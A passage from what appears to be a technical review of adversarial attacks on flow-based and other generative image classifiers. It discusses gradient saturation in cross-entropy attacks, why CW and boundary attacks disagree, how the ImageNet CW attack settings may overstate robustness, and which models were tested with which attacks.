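The flow classifiers were less robust than these models. Fetaya and colleagues allowed an L2 change of 0.13 on CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the budget in the table, and the boundary attack still fooled their classifiers on every image.

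On ImageNet, adversarial training lowers accuracy on average by about as much as the likelihood term does at β = 1, but adversarially trained models still classify 47% of images correctly under AutoAttack. CW fooled the β = 1 flow every time with an average change of about four grey levels. The comparison is rough because CW can change some pixels by more than four levels, which would exceed AutoAttack's L∞ limit.

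### Saturated class probabilities

Generative classifiers are prone to a form of gradient masking that comes from the size of their log-likelihoods. PGD usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x). With two classes and log-odds m in favour of the correct one, the loss and its gradient are

$$L=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \nabla_x L=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x m.$$

The fraction is the probability of the wrong class. When the classifier is very certain, this probability is tiny and so is the gradient. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient doesn't weaken it, but a gradient that rounds to zero stops the attack.

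A one-dimensional flow shows the effect. Let f(x) = sx, with latent means at −s/2 and +s/2. For every s, the class centres are at x = −0.5 and +0.5, and the boundary is at 0. The log-odds are s²x, so a larger s makes the classifier more certain without moving the boundary. The table gives the values at x = 0.5, with gradients as absolute values. The first row is the earlier toy model with means −1 and +1.

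| s | Log-odds | Probability of the wrong class | Cross-entropy gradient | Gradient of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 4 |
| 6 | 18 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 36 |
| 20 | 200 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 400 |

Neural networks usually compute in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The cross-entropy gradient in the last row is therefore exactly zero, and PGD stays at its starting point. The model would seem perfectly robust, although a change of just over 0.5 flips the label in all three cases. The gradient can already become zero at log-odds of about 17, where single precision rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1.

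The risk of saturation in a real flow depends on the distance between the class means. If two means are Δ apart and the flow fits the data, the log-likelihood of a typical image is Δ²/2 nats higher under its own class than under the other. With FlowGMM's random means on CIFAR-10, the difference is 3,072 nats, so a cross-entropy attack would have no gradient to follow. The class means of the ImageNet flow are at most about 4 apart, so the difference is at most about 8 nats and there is little risk of saturation.

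Several losses avoid the problem. CW uses the difference between two class scores, whose gradient does not shrink with confidence, as the last column of the table shows. One of the two APGD versions in AutoAttack maximizes the difference of logits ratio,

$$-\,\frac{l_y-\max_{k\neq y} l_k}{l_{(1)}-l_{(3)}},$$

where l₍₁₎ and l₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying all scores by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged. A third option is to minimize −log p(t | x) for a chosen wrong class t. At the start of an attack its gradient is close to that of the log-odds, provided the program works with log-probabilities throughout.

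Fetaya and colleagues and Mackowiak and colleagues both used CW, so saturation probably doesn't explain their results.

### When attacks disagree

On CIFAR-10, the detection-aware boundary attack always fooled both the classifier and the detector, while detection-aware CW rarely did. This gap is the second warning sign on the list. CW easily changed the label, so the classifier's gradients were informative, but the search usually failed when it also had to evade the detector.

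A mismatch in scale could be the reason. In Pope and colleagues' experiments, a change of one grey level could worsen Glow's score by 2.9 bits per dimension, or about 6,200 nats per image, but a lead of only about 14 nats gives the classifier 99.999% confidence. Once the density penalty becomes active, it may therefore outweigh the rest of the CW objective. This is an inference, and Fetaya and colleagues don't report the penalty's weight or the number of attack steps.

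On MNIST the order was reversed, so neither attack was stronger on both datasets. A sound evaluation would run both attacks and count an image as safe only if both failed.

Li and colleagues checked their autoencoder classifiers for gradient masking more thoroughly than the flow studies did. They transferred adversarial examples from substitute networks, and they ran SPSA, which estimates gradients from the class scores. Both attacks were less effective than PGD. On MNIST, for example, accuracy was 56% to 79% under SPSA, compared with 2% to 30% under PGD. They conclude that gradient masking is unlikely to explain their models' robustness.

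But their own results also show that PGD was not strong enough. The momentum iterative method, a variant of PGD that accumulates gradients over several steps, did more damage to their most robust classifier within the same budgets. Accuracy was 31% under PGD and 5% under the momentum method on MNIST, and 66% and 38% on airplanes and frogs. These classifiers draw ten random latent samples for each prediction, which makes their gradients noisy. Momentum may have helped because it averages out some of that noise.

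Fetaya and colleagues also note that Li and colleagues did not run the boundary attack.

### The settings of the ImageNet attack

The claim that fooling the ImageNet flow takes changes twice as large as fooling ResNet-50 is based on one attack, CW, with one value of c, the weight on fooling the classifier. The attack usually searches for a suitable c for each image, and Li and colleagues tried five values between 0.1 and 1,000. Mackowiak and colleagues used c = 10 throughout because it was the lowest value that fooled all their models every time, so it may have been higher than necessary for some of them.

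This would not matter with a perfect search, since in the toy model every large enough c gave the same result, but a real search moves in finite steps. Mackowiak and colleagues adjusted a variable w instead of the pixels themselves, with x = (tanh w + 1)/2 to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. They used the Adam optimizer with an initial learning rate of 0.01. A full step of that size changes each colour channel of a mid-grey pixel by about 0.005, and its overall colour by up to about 0.009. That is about as much as the entire difference between the flow at β = 1 and ResNet-50 (0.016 compared with 0.008).

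They report that while the attack shrinks the change, the image sometimes leaves the target class for one iteration. The classification part of the objective then pushes the image back in with a force proportional to c, possibly much further than necessary.

The two models can be compared fairly at the same κ, even though the flow uses log-likelihoods as scores and ResNet-50 uses logits, because κ applies to the difference between two scores. With equally frequent classes, that difference is the log-odds in both models, so κ = 0.01 requires the same lead. But the log-odds can change more steeply with the pixels in one model than in the other, so the same c can push one model's images much harder.

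The flow's near-total confidence in the wrong class suggested that the attack stopped before finding the smallest change that would flip the label. In a rough calculation with centres 4 apart, the flow scores the original image about 8 nats higher for its own class than for the target. At a confidence above 99.99%, it scores the attacked image at least 9 nats higher for the target. If this difference changed at a constant rate along the straight line from the original to the attacked image, the label would flip a little less than halfway. The required change would then be about 0.0075 instead of 0.016, and the flow's advantage over ResNet-50 would disappear.

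A constant rate is unlikely, though, and the boundary could be very close to the attacked image, so the factor of two may be overstated by an unknown amount. Anyone with the released models could check where the boundary lies by repeatedly halving the line between the original and the attacked image, which takes about ten evaluations per image.

Mackowiak and colleagues consider the twofold gap real and consistent with what Li and colleagues found on images of airplanes and frogs. They do not treat the high confidence as a sign that the attack stopped too early.

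Using random target classes may also have favoured the flow. Athalye and colleagues recommend such targets on ImageNet because confusing two similar dog breeds means little, but they note that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. An untargeted attack would need smaller changes to the input, perhaps much smaller ones for a flow whose similar classes overlap.

The CW search was probably unreliable on the flow trained without labels (β = 0). CW doesn't limit the size of the change, yet it failed on 10% of the images when it ignored the detector, 26% with a detection penalty of 66, and 7% with a penalty of 1,000. A heavier penalty should make the task harder, so the failure rate should not have dropped. The large average change of 0.033 on this model is therefore poor evidence that robustness keeps growing as β falls below 1.

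### Which models faced which attacks

The table lists the attacks used in the studies of flows and related classifiers. "Other attacks" includes those that don't use the model's gradients and those that edit the latent vector.

| Model | Gradient-based attacks on the label | Other attacks on the label | Detection-aware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow with linear head | none | none | none |
| Residual-flow hybrid | none | none | none |
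| IB-INN on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | none | none | none |
| Fully invertible RevNet | none | logit swaps | no detector |
| i-ResNet, classification only | fast gradient sign, PGD, CW | latent edits | no detector |
| Class-conditional Glow | CW | boundary | CW, boundary |
| ImageNet flow classifier | CW | none | CW |
| Autoencoder classifiers | fast gradient sign, PGD, momentum, CW | SPSA, transferred | one side experiment |
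| Score-based classifier | PGD | none | no detector |
| JEM | PGD | boundary, pointwise | none |

The table leaves out Pope and colleagues' attacks on Glow and RealNVP because those models had no classifier. It also leaves out the later AutoAttack tests of JEM.

Only two flow classifiers in the table were tested against detection-aware attacks, and only the class-conditional Glow was tested against the boundary attack, which was decisive on CIFAR-10. An obvious next test would be to run that attack on the ImageNet flow. AutoAttack would be useful for checking the labels, but its four attacks are not designed to keep the density typical, so it can't replace an adaptive attack on the detector.

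It is unclear whether anyone has run AutoAttack on a flow classifier, computed a useful certified radius for one, or attacked TarFlow or its successors when they are used as classifiers.
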